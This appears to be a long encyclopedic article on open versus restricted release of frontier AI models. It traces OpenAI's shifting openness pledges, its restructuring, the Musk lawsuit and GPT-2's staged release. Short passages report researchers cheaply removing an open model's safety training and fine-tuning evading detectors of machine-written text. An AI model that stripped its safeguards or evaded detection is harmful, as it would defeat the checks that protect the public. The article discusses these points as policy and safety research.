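# Broad distribution of AI capability and restricted release of frontier models

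## What it means to distribute or restrict an AI model

The companies that build AI models also decide who may use them. Broad distribution means making AI capability available to as many people and organisations as possible, by any route. Restricted release means giving only chosen users access to a model or some of its capabilities. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Few companies can build them, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make them valuable also seem to make them dangerous if misused. Supporters of broad distribution usually defend it as a safeguard against concentration of power, in which a few companies, states or people gain control that others cannot check.

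In April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, restricted some of its models and also announced a goal of distributing AI widely. On 16 April it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and reserved it for customers in a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. Ten days later *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set the goal of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". *Твърде опасен за хората?*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian retelling of a TIME magazine story, names two more models restricted that April: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and Claude Mythos, from its rival Anthropic. Both companies imposed the limits voluntarily. In a single announcement in June, OpenAI declared its belief in "broad access" to its new GPT-5.6 models but, at the US government's request, limited them at first to a small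 group of trusted partners, according to the text quoted in Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*.

Whether a company contradicts itself by doing this depends partly on what it promised to distribute.

### Five things a company can share

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies at least four meanings of "democratising" AI: spreading its use, development, profits or governance. A company can support development by sharing a model's weights or its know-how, and it can share either without the other, so there are five things it can share in all. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Know-how means the methods, code and data with which others could build something similar. Sharing governance means giving outsiders a say in decisions about the model, such as which requests it refuses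 and who gets access.

Any of these can spread without the others. A public chatbot lets anyone use a model while the company keeps the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example, which approved customers could query over the internet but could not download. Google Research once published a paper on a technique for imitating visual styles but withheld the code to restrict its use, citing the risk of misuse. Seger and colleagues report that eleven days later, one person had used the paper's know-how to reproduce the technique on a public image model, and then published the result.

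People can also benefit from an AI model without using it. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using an AI tool for discovering drugs, and others could use it to find toxins. Seger and colleagues suggest that a few designated users could run such a tool under controls while the medicines reach anyone who needs them. A company could also share its profits without giving anyone else access to its model. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, it would bind itself to donate part of its profits once they passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output.

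People most easily confuse a say in decisions with the other items. Shevlane separates them using a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it. Publishing the weights can make collective control harder, because no later vote can bind people who already hold copies. Conversely, a public that wanted strict limits on a dangerous model could democratically choose them, so that many people had a say but few could use the model. The restrictions of April 2026 fit neither case, since the companies themselves chose both the limits and the users.

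### The degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Until about 2023, much public argument had treated release as a choice between open and closed. In this gradient, moving from closed to open loosens control over risk but makes auditing and outside research easier. Staged release means publishing smaller or weaker versions first and stronger ones later. Because it describes timing, it can be combined with most of the other levels. Solaiman also treats the choice between selected users and the general public as separate from the technical means of access.

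That choice of users has since become central, so a scale for the models of 2026 needs more levels at the closed end. The most closed level is internal use, where only the developer's staff run the model. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether future frontier models should stay there, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. The next two levels are chosen partners, whom the developer picks by name, and trusted access, for which anyone may apply. Hosted access for all, which companies call general availability, keeps the model on the provider's computers and lets anyone who accepts the terms and pays any fee use it through an app or a programming interface (API). With open weights, the developer posts the weights for download. Full publication adds the training data and code, as the BigScience project did with BLOOM, a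 language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open.

The table shows a hypothetical model, M, which writes software and finds security flaws in existing programs, at each successive level of release. "Safeguards" are the filters and training that make a model refuse or redirect certain requests, and "fine-tuning" is further training on new examples.

| Degree of release | Who can use M | Who can alter M | Who can inspect M | Who can withdraw M |
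|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer and any outsiders it invites | The developer |
| Chosen partners | Organisations that the developer picks | The developer; partners only with tools it gives them | Partners, by testing M's answers | The developer, by ending an agreement |
| Trusted access | Applicants who pass vetting | The developer; users only with tools it gives them | Vetted users, by testing M's answers with fewer refusals | The developer, user by user |
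| Hosted access for all | Anyone who accepts the terms and pays | The developer; customers too if it sells fine-tuning | Anyone, by testing M's answers | The developer, for one user or for everyone |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware, or a customer of any firm that runs M | Anyone with hardware and skill, who can also strip the safeguards | Anyone, down to the weights | Nobody |
| Full publication | The same people as with open weights | The same people, who can also retrain M on different data | Anyone, including data and code | Nobody |

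Most steps up the ladder add users, but the step from hosted access to open weights also changes who controls the model. Shevlane explains that a model is both a tool, which people can use, and information, which people can copy. Hosting lets a developer offer use of the tool without releasing the information. A developer who releases the information can't finely control its use by choosing how much to share, because no amount allows only beneficial uses. For example, Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot that tended to give offensive replies, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable until users found substitute code online, which gave them its full capabilities.

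*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. A developer loses all of these abilities over any copy that someone downloads. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that nobody can close a model once its developer has opened it. A cautious developer can therefore restrict access at first and still open the model later.

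Restricted releases can also leak. Partners can share passwords or files. Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

### Availability and usable access

A model's place on the ladder shows what people are allowed to do with it, which may differ from what they can do in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides practical access into three parts: resources, technical usability, and utility for the person concerned. Its clearest figures are for resources. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models of its time, but users who wanted to run it on their own machines needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at reduced numerical precision, and 12 at its original precision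 with full-length inputs. At about $25,000 a chip, that came to between $200,000 and $300,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, needed about $256,000 worth of chips. GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI did not release, cost customers $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $30 per million output tokens.

These figures are from early 2025, and prices change quickly, but they show that a closed model with a cheap interface can reach more people than an open one of similar capability. Open models can also reach people through other companies that host them. Solaiman and colleagues found Llama available through third parties at $5 and $16 per million tokens. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek's could run on a personal computer, though they were less capable. Open weights therefore mainly distribute the ability to become a provider or to work without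 one, and organisations with hardware and engineers gain that ability first.

Access can fail for other reasons too. A provider may block whole countries, a model may work badly in a user's language, and an app may switch to a different model without looking any different.

### The argument for wide distribution

Altman's text starts from the fear that a few companies might alone control AI far more capable than people. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was one of the earliest academic analyses of whether openness would prevent that. Bostrom used "openness" to mean chiefly the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He reasoned that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the frontier and a single one is less likely to monopolise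 the benefits. Rivals with similar capabilities then limit what any one of them can impose on the rest.

Copying software costs almost nothing, so once several firms can run a model, competition pushes its price down close to the cost of running it. This reduces investment, since a company that cannot earn high profits from one idea has less reason to fund the next. Bostrom found the economic research inconclusive about how large that reduction would be.

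Wider distribution also brings scrutiny from people with no stake in the product. Bostrom thought this would help safety more than performance, because developers get frequent objective feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, which leaves more room for wishful thinking about safety. But much of this scrutiny does not require published weights. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send a developer their tools for analysing a model's inner workings, and the developer could run them and return the results. This depends on the developer's cooperation, which developers with something to hide have the least reason to give.

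Defenders, such as people who maintain software or protect hospitals, need strong tools. A restriction may keep those tools from them for longer than from well-funded attackers, who can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a foreign model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a simple model of this delay. Each group finds a substitute for the withheld model at a constant rate λ, so it waits 1/λ years on average, and its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). The baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of 1.43 years. The chance of still lacking a substitute after one year is about 39% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. On these numbers, an immediate release would increase defenders' access more than adversaries'.

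Commey's rates are assumptions, and he does not conclude that release is better. His model includes a third group, opportunists with little money or skill, whose rate is close to zero. Without release, they would have almost no way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly all of it.

The argument for broad distribution depends on the premise that access to models is what separates the powerful from everyone else. Shevlane doubts this and compares AI with handcuffs. Making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power to arrest people, because only the police have the legal authority to use them that way. Similarly, an employee cannot use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. Bostrom raised a related difficulty. If algorithms become free, the leaders will be those with the most computing power, who are the already wealthy. Someone who fears that a single company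 will pull far ahead may still prefer that outcome because it spreads influence more widely, but it would not make power equal.

### The argument for restriction

The case for restricting a model starts with misuse. Some capabilities help a few legitimate users a little and a few malicious users a great deal, as with the drug-discovery tool. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools, so withholding a model achieves little if a comparable one is already public.

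The argument's strength comes mostly from the fact that publishing a model's weights can't be undone. Developers are bad at predicting a new model's effects, and those effects can change as other tools appear. Safeguards offer little protection once the weights are out. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open model for less than $200 of computing, so tests of the original are a poor guide to how altered copies will behave. A mistake in a hosted release can also do lasting damage, but the provider can stop adding to it.

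Attackers may exploit a new capability before defenders have adapted, so a developer can give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. Commey counts this head start as a success only if defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the window before release lasts τ years, the chance of success is μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)). If, for illustration, defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and adversaries need Commey's figure of 1.05 years, a three-month window succeeds about 35% of the time and a one-year window about 64%. Extending the window further adds little, because the chance can't exceed 68%, and defenders outside the selected group remain without the model in the meantime. Under these assumptions, faster patching helps more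 than a longer window.

Bostrom adds to the case for restriction an argument about racing between developers. Suppose that making a very advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a long lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with ten close rivals may lose its place to a rival that skips it. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one would. A developer also risks falling behind if it adopts any safety measure that makes its system slower or weaker.

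The case for restriction also assumes that the restriction holds and that those who keep the model use the time well. *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, a July 2026 opinion column in Business Standard, lists three requirements for the first: the developers comply, the technology does not leak, and nobody copies it. The column calls these "fairly stringent assumptions". The Stable Diffusion leak and the 11-day copy of Google's technique support that judgement, although both involve systems far smaller and easier to reproduce than a frontier model of 2026. The second depends on the company's conduct. Shevlane concedes that a developer with a product to sell may decide badly about who gets what, and proposes that governments or independent bodies set the rules.

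Having several developers close to the frontier is a protection in the first argument and the source of danger in the second, and publication produces both effects. How someone weighs them depends on whether they fear a monopolist more than an accident or an attack. Bostrom thought nearly any form of openness was desirable in the near term. For humanity's long-term survival, he thought closer competition probably did more harm than good, but he recommended openness about safety methods, goals and plans in any case. He called these conclusions tentative, and he wrote before there were any frontier language models to release.

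### Promises and legal forms

Bostrom also considered a compromise in which a developer publishes freely while AI is weak and stops when it becomes dangerous. He objected that if a developer keeps the option of closing, its present openness does not credibly commit it to sharing later, and preventing a later monopoly was a main reason for being open. A company's promise to distribute AI has the same weakness unless something can hold the company to it.

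An AI developer's legal form governs where its money goes and whose interests its directors must serve, but none of the three forms described here, by itself, obliges a developer to release or withhold a model. A nonprofit has no owners entitled to its profits and must spend its income on its stated purpose. A capped-profit company lets investors earn returns up to a fixed limit and passes anything beyond that to another body, in OpenAI's case a nonprofit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

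## OpenAI's promise to share AI and its change from charity to company

OpenAI has used all three of these forms, and what it promised to share has changed with them. It started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as co-chairs. In *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) set out to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, Amazon Web Services and other donors had committed $1 billion, but the laboratory expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

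These pledges concerned research. OpenAI had no product and therefore no customers, so publishing was its main way of sharing its work. Only the patent pledge was firm, because researchers were encouraged but not required to publish.

OpenAI has removed the word "safely" from its 2015 announcement. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on the day it came out, and in her copy the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. The version now on the website is still dated 11 December 2015, but the sentence ends with "as possible". It is unclear when or why OpenAI made the change. The original wording would suit the company better today, because a laboratory that withholds a dangerous model can claim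 to be following it.

In interviews, Altman and Musk went further than the announcement. Altman said at the launch that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", and he expected this to include a system more intelligent than people. Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have powers that others lacked. Their colleagues were more careful. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, said within weeks that OpenAI shared its work by default but had no obligation to share everything. In January 2016 Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, said that everything except the mission was a tactic.

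### The 2016 email and the 2018 Charter

Ilya Sutskever, the research director, was already planning for less openness. On 2 January 2016 he emailed Musk about an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex that asked whether AI should be open. In the email, published by Internal Tech Emails, an archive of technology executives' correspondence, he considered a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes very quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. He argued that if this can happen and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power build the unsafe kind, so OpenAI should "start being less open" as advanced AI came nearer. He explained that OpenAI's name meant everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

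Sutskever also wrote, in a parenthesis quoted by VentureBeat, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". From this, TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that OpenAI's openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes another message that supports that reading, in which Musk told Altman three days before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent".

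The email also counts in OpenAI's favor on one point, because Sutskever gave a safety reason for becoming less open years before the company had a product to protect. OpenAI can't have invented that reason later to excuse a commercial decision. But recruits who read the announcement could not have known that, within a month, one of its two named authors would write privately about when to stop sharing.

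OpenAI's tax filings changed in a similar way. Fortune (2026) found that the mission statements for 2016 and 2017 included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The programmer Simon Willison, who also compared the filings, dates its removal to 2018.

In the same year, OpenAI published its Charter, which set out roughly what Sutskever had told Musk. Its aim was for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity, and it defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". It still published most of its research, but it expected to publish less in future because of "safety and security concerns", and it expected sharing research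 on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

A promise of benefits is easier to keep than a promise to publish, because people can benefit from an AI system they never use, as patients would from the drug-discovery tool described earlier. It is also harder to check. Anyone can see whether a laboratory has published its code, but the company itself judges whether it has achieved "the benefit of all".

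The Charter contained one unusually specific commitment: if another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This commitment addressed Bostrom's worry about racing, though OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

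### "Our principles" and access to products

By April 2026 OpenAI was promising access to its products. Altman wrote of putting "easy-to-use AI systems with a lot of compute power" into everyone's hands, and of users who could rely on OpenAI's services for increasingly valuable tasks. He did not promise to publish research. He mentioned model weights only once, when he called the company's early worry about releasing the weights of its language model GPT-2 "misplaced". He credited that episode with leading to iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each.

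In one respect, this text is closer to OpenAI's 2015 position than the Charter is. The main danger it describes is again that a few companies will control the technology, and its remedy is again to give the technology itself to many people. But people now receive it as customers of the company. Altman counted OpenAI's spending on data centres, which he admitted looks weird beside its revenue, as work towards "universal prosperity", since more computing power would make AI cheaper.

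He also wrote that access alone would not be enough and that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". He did not name a process or any decision that OpenAI would hand over. He said OpenAI might sometimes have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience", and would be open about when and why its principles changed. In place of the Charter's rule about assisting a rival, he expected periods when OpenAI would collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before further work. He did not say what would trigger such a period. The Charter, including that rule, is still on OpenAI's website.

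### The capped-profit company

OpenAI attributes its change of legal form to the cost of computing. In 2017, its researchers were building an AI to play the video game Dota and found that they needed far more computing power than expected. OpenAI later published a timeline quoting an email that gave Sutskever's view that AGI could be achieved with less than $10 billion of hardware if spending rose exponentially each year. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) states that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of the $1 billion announced at the launch. Musk had proposed the $1 billion figure because a target of $100 million would make them sound "hopeless", and had offered to cover whatever others did not give.

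By late 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, he wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and the others refused because they believed no individual should have absolute control. He then suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and left in February 2018. That December he told them that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

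In March 2019 the founders set up a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected lower limits for later rounds. A $10 million investment could therefore return up to $1 billion, and any further returns would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the new company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

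The cap distributed profits, one of the five things a company can share, and left decisions about releasing models to OpenAI. It would also matter only if the company succeeded on an extraordinary scale. Otherwise, investors would have much the same incentives as shareholders in an ordinary firm, including an incentive to keep valuable models from rivals.

Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and a total of $13 billion by 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In return, it received a limited share of future profits, became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and gained rights to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, including a licence for the language model GPT-3. In principle, the deal excluded AGI, the system that mattered most to OpenAI's mission, and the nonprofit's board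 would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

### The recapitalisation of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters. These officials supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. OpenAI completed a revised version of the plan on 28 October 2025. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, with ordinary shares and no cap on returns, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

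The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth around $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. By 2026 the Foundation's stake had fallen to 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%.

The recapitalisation gave the nonprofit more if OpenAI has ordinary success and less in the extreme case for which the founders had designed the cap. Suppose investors and staff could have received $500 billion in total before reaching their caps. If the company eventually paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, while a 26% share would bring it $104 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the old rules, while the new share would bring it $1.3 trillion,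 not counting any extra shares.

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so its formal power does not depend on the size of its stake. Delaware's attorney general set conditions in a statement of no objection, and California's did so in a memorandum of understanding. On matters of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board.

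This committee can require the company to add protections to a model or halt its release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Few AI companies have given a body outside their commercial board that power in writing. But the committee has no duty to use it, and when the attorneys general agreed to these terms, nearly all of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company. The terms also do not let the committee order OpenAI to publish research, release weights or open a restricted model to more users.

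Microsoft's new contract, signed at the same time, further reduced the special treatment of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, now including models built after AGI, and an independent panel would have to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. The contract also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, so its freedom to publish weights now depended partly on its agreement with Microsoft, its largest corporate partner.

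### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had meanwhile asked the courts to enforce the founding promise. In his first complaint, quoted by Fortune (2024), he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. He withdrew that suit and filed another in a federal court in California in August 2024. By the trial, two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained for the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a stated charitable purpose, and the holder must use it for that purpose. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

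Musk first had to prove that his donations had created such a trust. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called that question "a toss-up" when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. In January 2026 she still found the evidence unclear but sent the claim to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

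The trial began in Oakland in late April and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" after 2019 by moving its employees and intellectual property into the for-profit. He said that after Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023, the company had abandoned its commitment to open-sourcing and safety and enriched insiders. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that he compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. Molo also questioned Brockman about an early journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

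OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his $38 million without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce. They argued that he had supported a for-profit company himself and objected only after losing the contest for control and founding a for-profit competitor, xAI. Both sides also used the founders' private notes. Musk's court filing quoted Brockman's conclusion from November 2017 that "we truly want the b-corp". OpenAI responded by publishing more of the notes, in which Altman proposed telling Musk that the others would carry on with OpenAI and that he was free to build AI inside Tesla.

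OpenAI's best evidence on openness was Musk's "Yup", which shows that he accepted in 2016 that the laboratory would publish less as it neared advanced AI. But Sutskever had asked him to accept secrecy as a protection against a dangerous takeoff, when OpenAI was a pure nonprofit. Agreeing to that is different from agreeing that one company might license the technology for profit. Musk's position is also difficult, because by early 2018 he was proposing to merge the laboratory into a carmaker with shareholders.

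On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late, which left these questions unresolved. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk had argued that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when the 2023 investment removed the caps on profit. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that the for-profit had existed since 2019.

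Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip the remaining questions once they found that a claim had been filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. The court therefore made no finding on whether a charitable trust existed, whether its terms included publishing research or code, or whether OpenAI broke them. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called the decision "substantive" and claimed that the jury had found Musk's stories to be untrue, but the verdict form does not support so broad a reading.

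A victory for Musk might not have made the models public either, because none of the remedies he sought, as Michigan Public reports them, would have required OpenAI to publish a model. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to be removed from their posts, and the court to dismantle the for-profit company.

Musk promised to appeal. Because other claims in the case were still open, he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the part he had lost, and he asked for one on 19 May. Mondaq reports that by mid-August she had not ruled and he had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI brought an appeal in the summer of 2026, but in a different case, about trade secrets.

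The unresolved claims concern competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals through exclusive licences, exclusive supply of computing power and limits on where OpenAI's investors could put their money. Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about these claims, citing "fierce competition" in AI, and on 1 July appointed a mediator. The competition claims bear on distribution more directly than the charity claims did, because an exclusive licence limits which companies may offer a model to the public.

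### Capital, cheap products and control

No court has ruled on the merits, so OpenAI's defence has to be judged on the evidence. Its first part, the limited claim that a charity could not have raised the money, is well supported. The nonprofit collected roughly $135 million from donors, and Microsoft alone later invested nearly a hundred times as much. Musk, who later had the strongest reason to deny the claim, wrote in 2018 that the work needed billions of dollars a year. Donations might have been larger if he had not quarrelled with the others and withheld funding during the 2017 talks, but even the full $1 billion would not have paid for one year at the rate he named.

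But OpenAI needed so much money because of a choice it had made. Its Charter committed it to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would have too little influence. A laboratory that only studied safety or published smaller systems would have needed far less. Someone who shares Bostrom's fear of close races may doubt that another competitor at the frontier served humanity, while someone who fears a monopoly by Google, as Musk and Altman did, will think the expense justified.

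Raising private capital also gave OpenAI a motive for secrecy that appears in neither the 2016 email nor the Charter. Investors who pay for an expensive model expect the company to charge for it, and free copies would undercut the price. A company would therefore keep the weights and sell access whether it feared misuse or wanted revenue. OpenAI may sincerely hold both reasons, but it cites only safety and security in its statements of principle, so readers can't tell from them how much each reason affects a given decision.

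The second part of the defence is that cheap and free products fulfil the mission. In 2024 OpenAI reported that hundreds of millions of people used the free version of its chatbot every day. It also reported that Digital Green, which advises farmers in Kenya and India, had cut the cost of its service a hundredfold, and that a hospital group in Rhode Island had rewritten its surgical consent forms for a sixth-grade reading level. OpenAI chose these examples itself, and another, that its tools could bring Albania into the European Union up to 5.5 years sooner, was a forecast. The number of users is still hard to dismiss. Most of them could not have run a large model at home even if OpenAI had published it, so a free chatbot has probably given more people access to AI than published code would have.

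Users do not control OpenAI's models. OpenAI sets the price, decides which requests a model refuses, and can withdraw the model or reserve a stronger one for selected customers, as it did with GPT-Rosalind. In Shevlane's terms, users have gained some freedom to act but no power over the provider. OpenAI can answer that this control lets it correct dangerous mistakes, and that unhappy customers can go to a competitor. Competition limits what one company can impose, but it leaves the decisions with a few companies, which is the outcome Altman warned against. His test requires that people outside the laboratories take part in the key decisions. So far, the outsiders with the most power over OpenAI are two state attorneys general, its investors and Microsoft, while the hundreds of millions of people who use its products have no vote.

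## GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, from published weights to a paid service

Between 2019 and 2023 OpenAI went from publishing its language models to selling access to them and keeping most details of their design secret. In 2019 it published the weights of GPT-2 in stages. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through a hosted service, and in 2023 it would not disclose even the size of GPT-4. It cited safety each time and, from 2020, business reasons as well.

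### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and the model could continue almost any opening passage in coherent prose. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

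OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

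The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. According to IEEE Spectrum, AI laboratories routinely shared data, code and trained models at the time, so the decision also broke a professional norm.

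In May OpenAI turned its one-off decision into a staged release. It had published a version with 124 million parameters in February, and it added one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI, 2019).

### What OpenAI studied while it waited

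During those nine months OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research organisations under non-commercial agreements. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported that in an early round, where a person had picked out the better samples, 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

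In a later round, this time without a human editor, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant.

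OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. But comparing each version only with the one already public could justify a long series of small steps that add up to a large one. The study also covered a single news topic, and it measured whether readers found a story credible, not whether it changed their opinions. Some readers were not fooled, including one who rejected a story from the 355-million-parameter version because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

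Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect automatically. OpenAI's simplest detector, which counted words and pairs of words, was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A stronger detector, built on Facebook's language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest version, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9%.

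If a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds will catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. Someone trying to avoid detection could also fine-tune the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of another of its detectors fell from at least 83% to 76%.

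The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts, then prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The generated text used each movement's vocabulary and mostly matched its ideology, although the white supremacist output included a few lines attacking Christianity. A detector built for a similar model, Grover, identified only a small share of this text. But because it almost never mislabelled human writing, the researchers suggested that even a few detections from one network of accounts could justify suspicion. They had not yet tested whether readers would take the propaganda for genuine.

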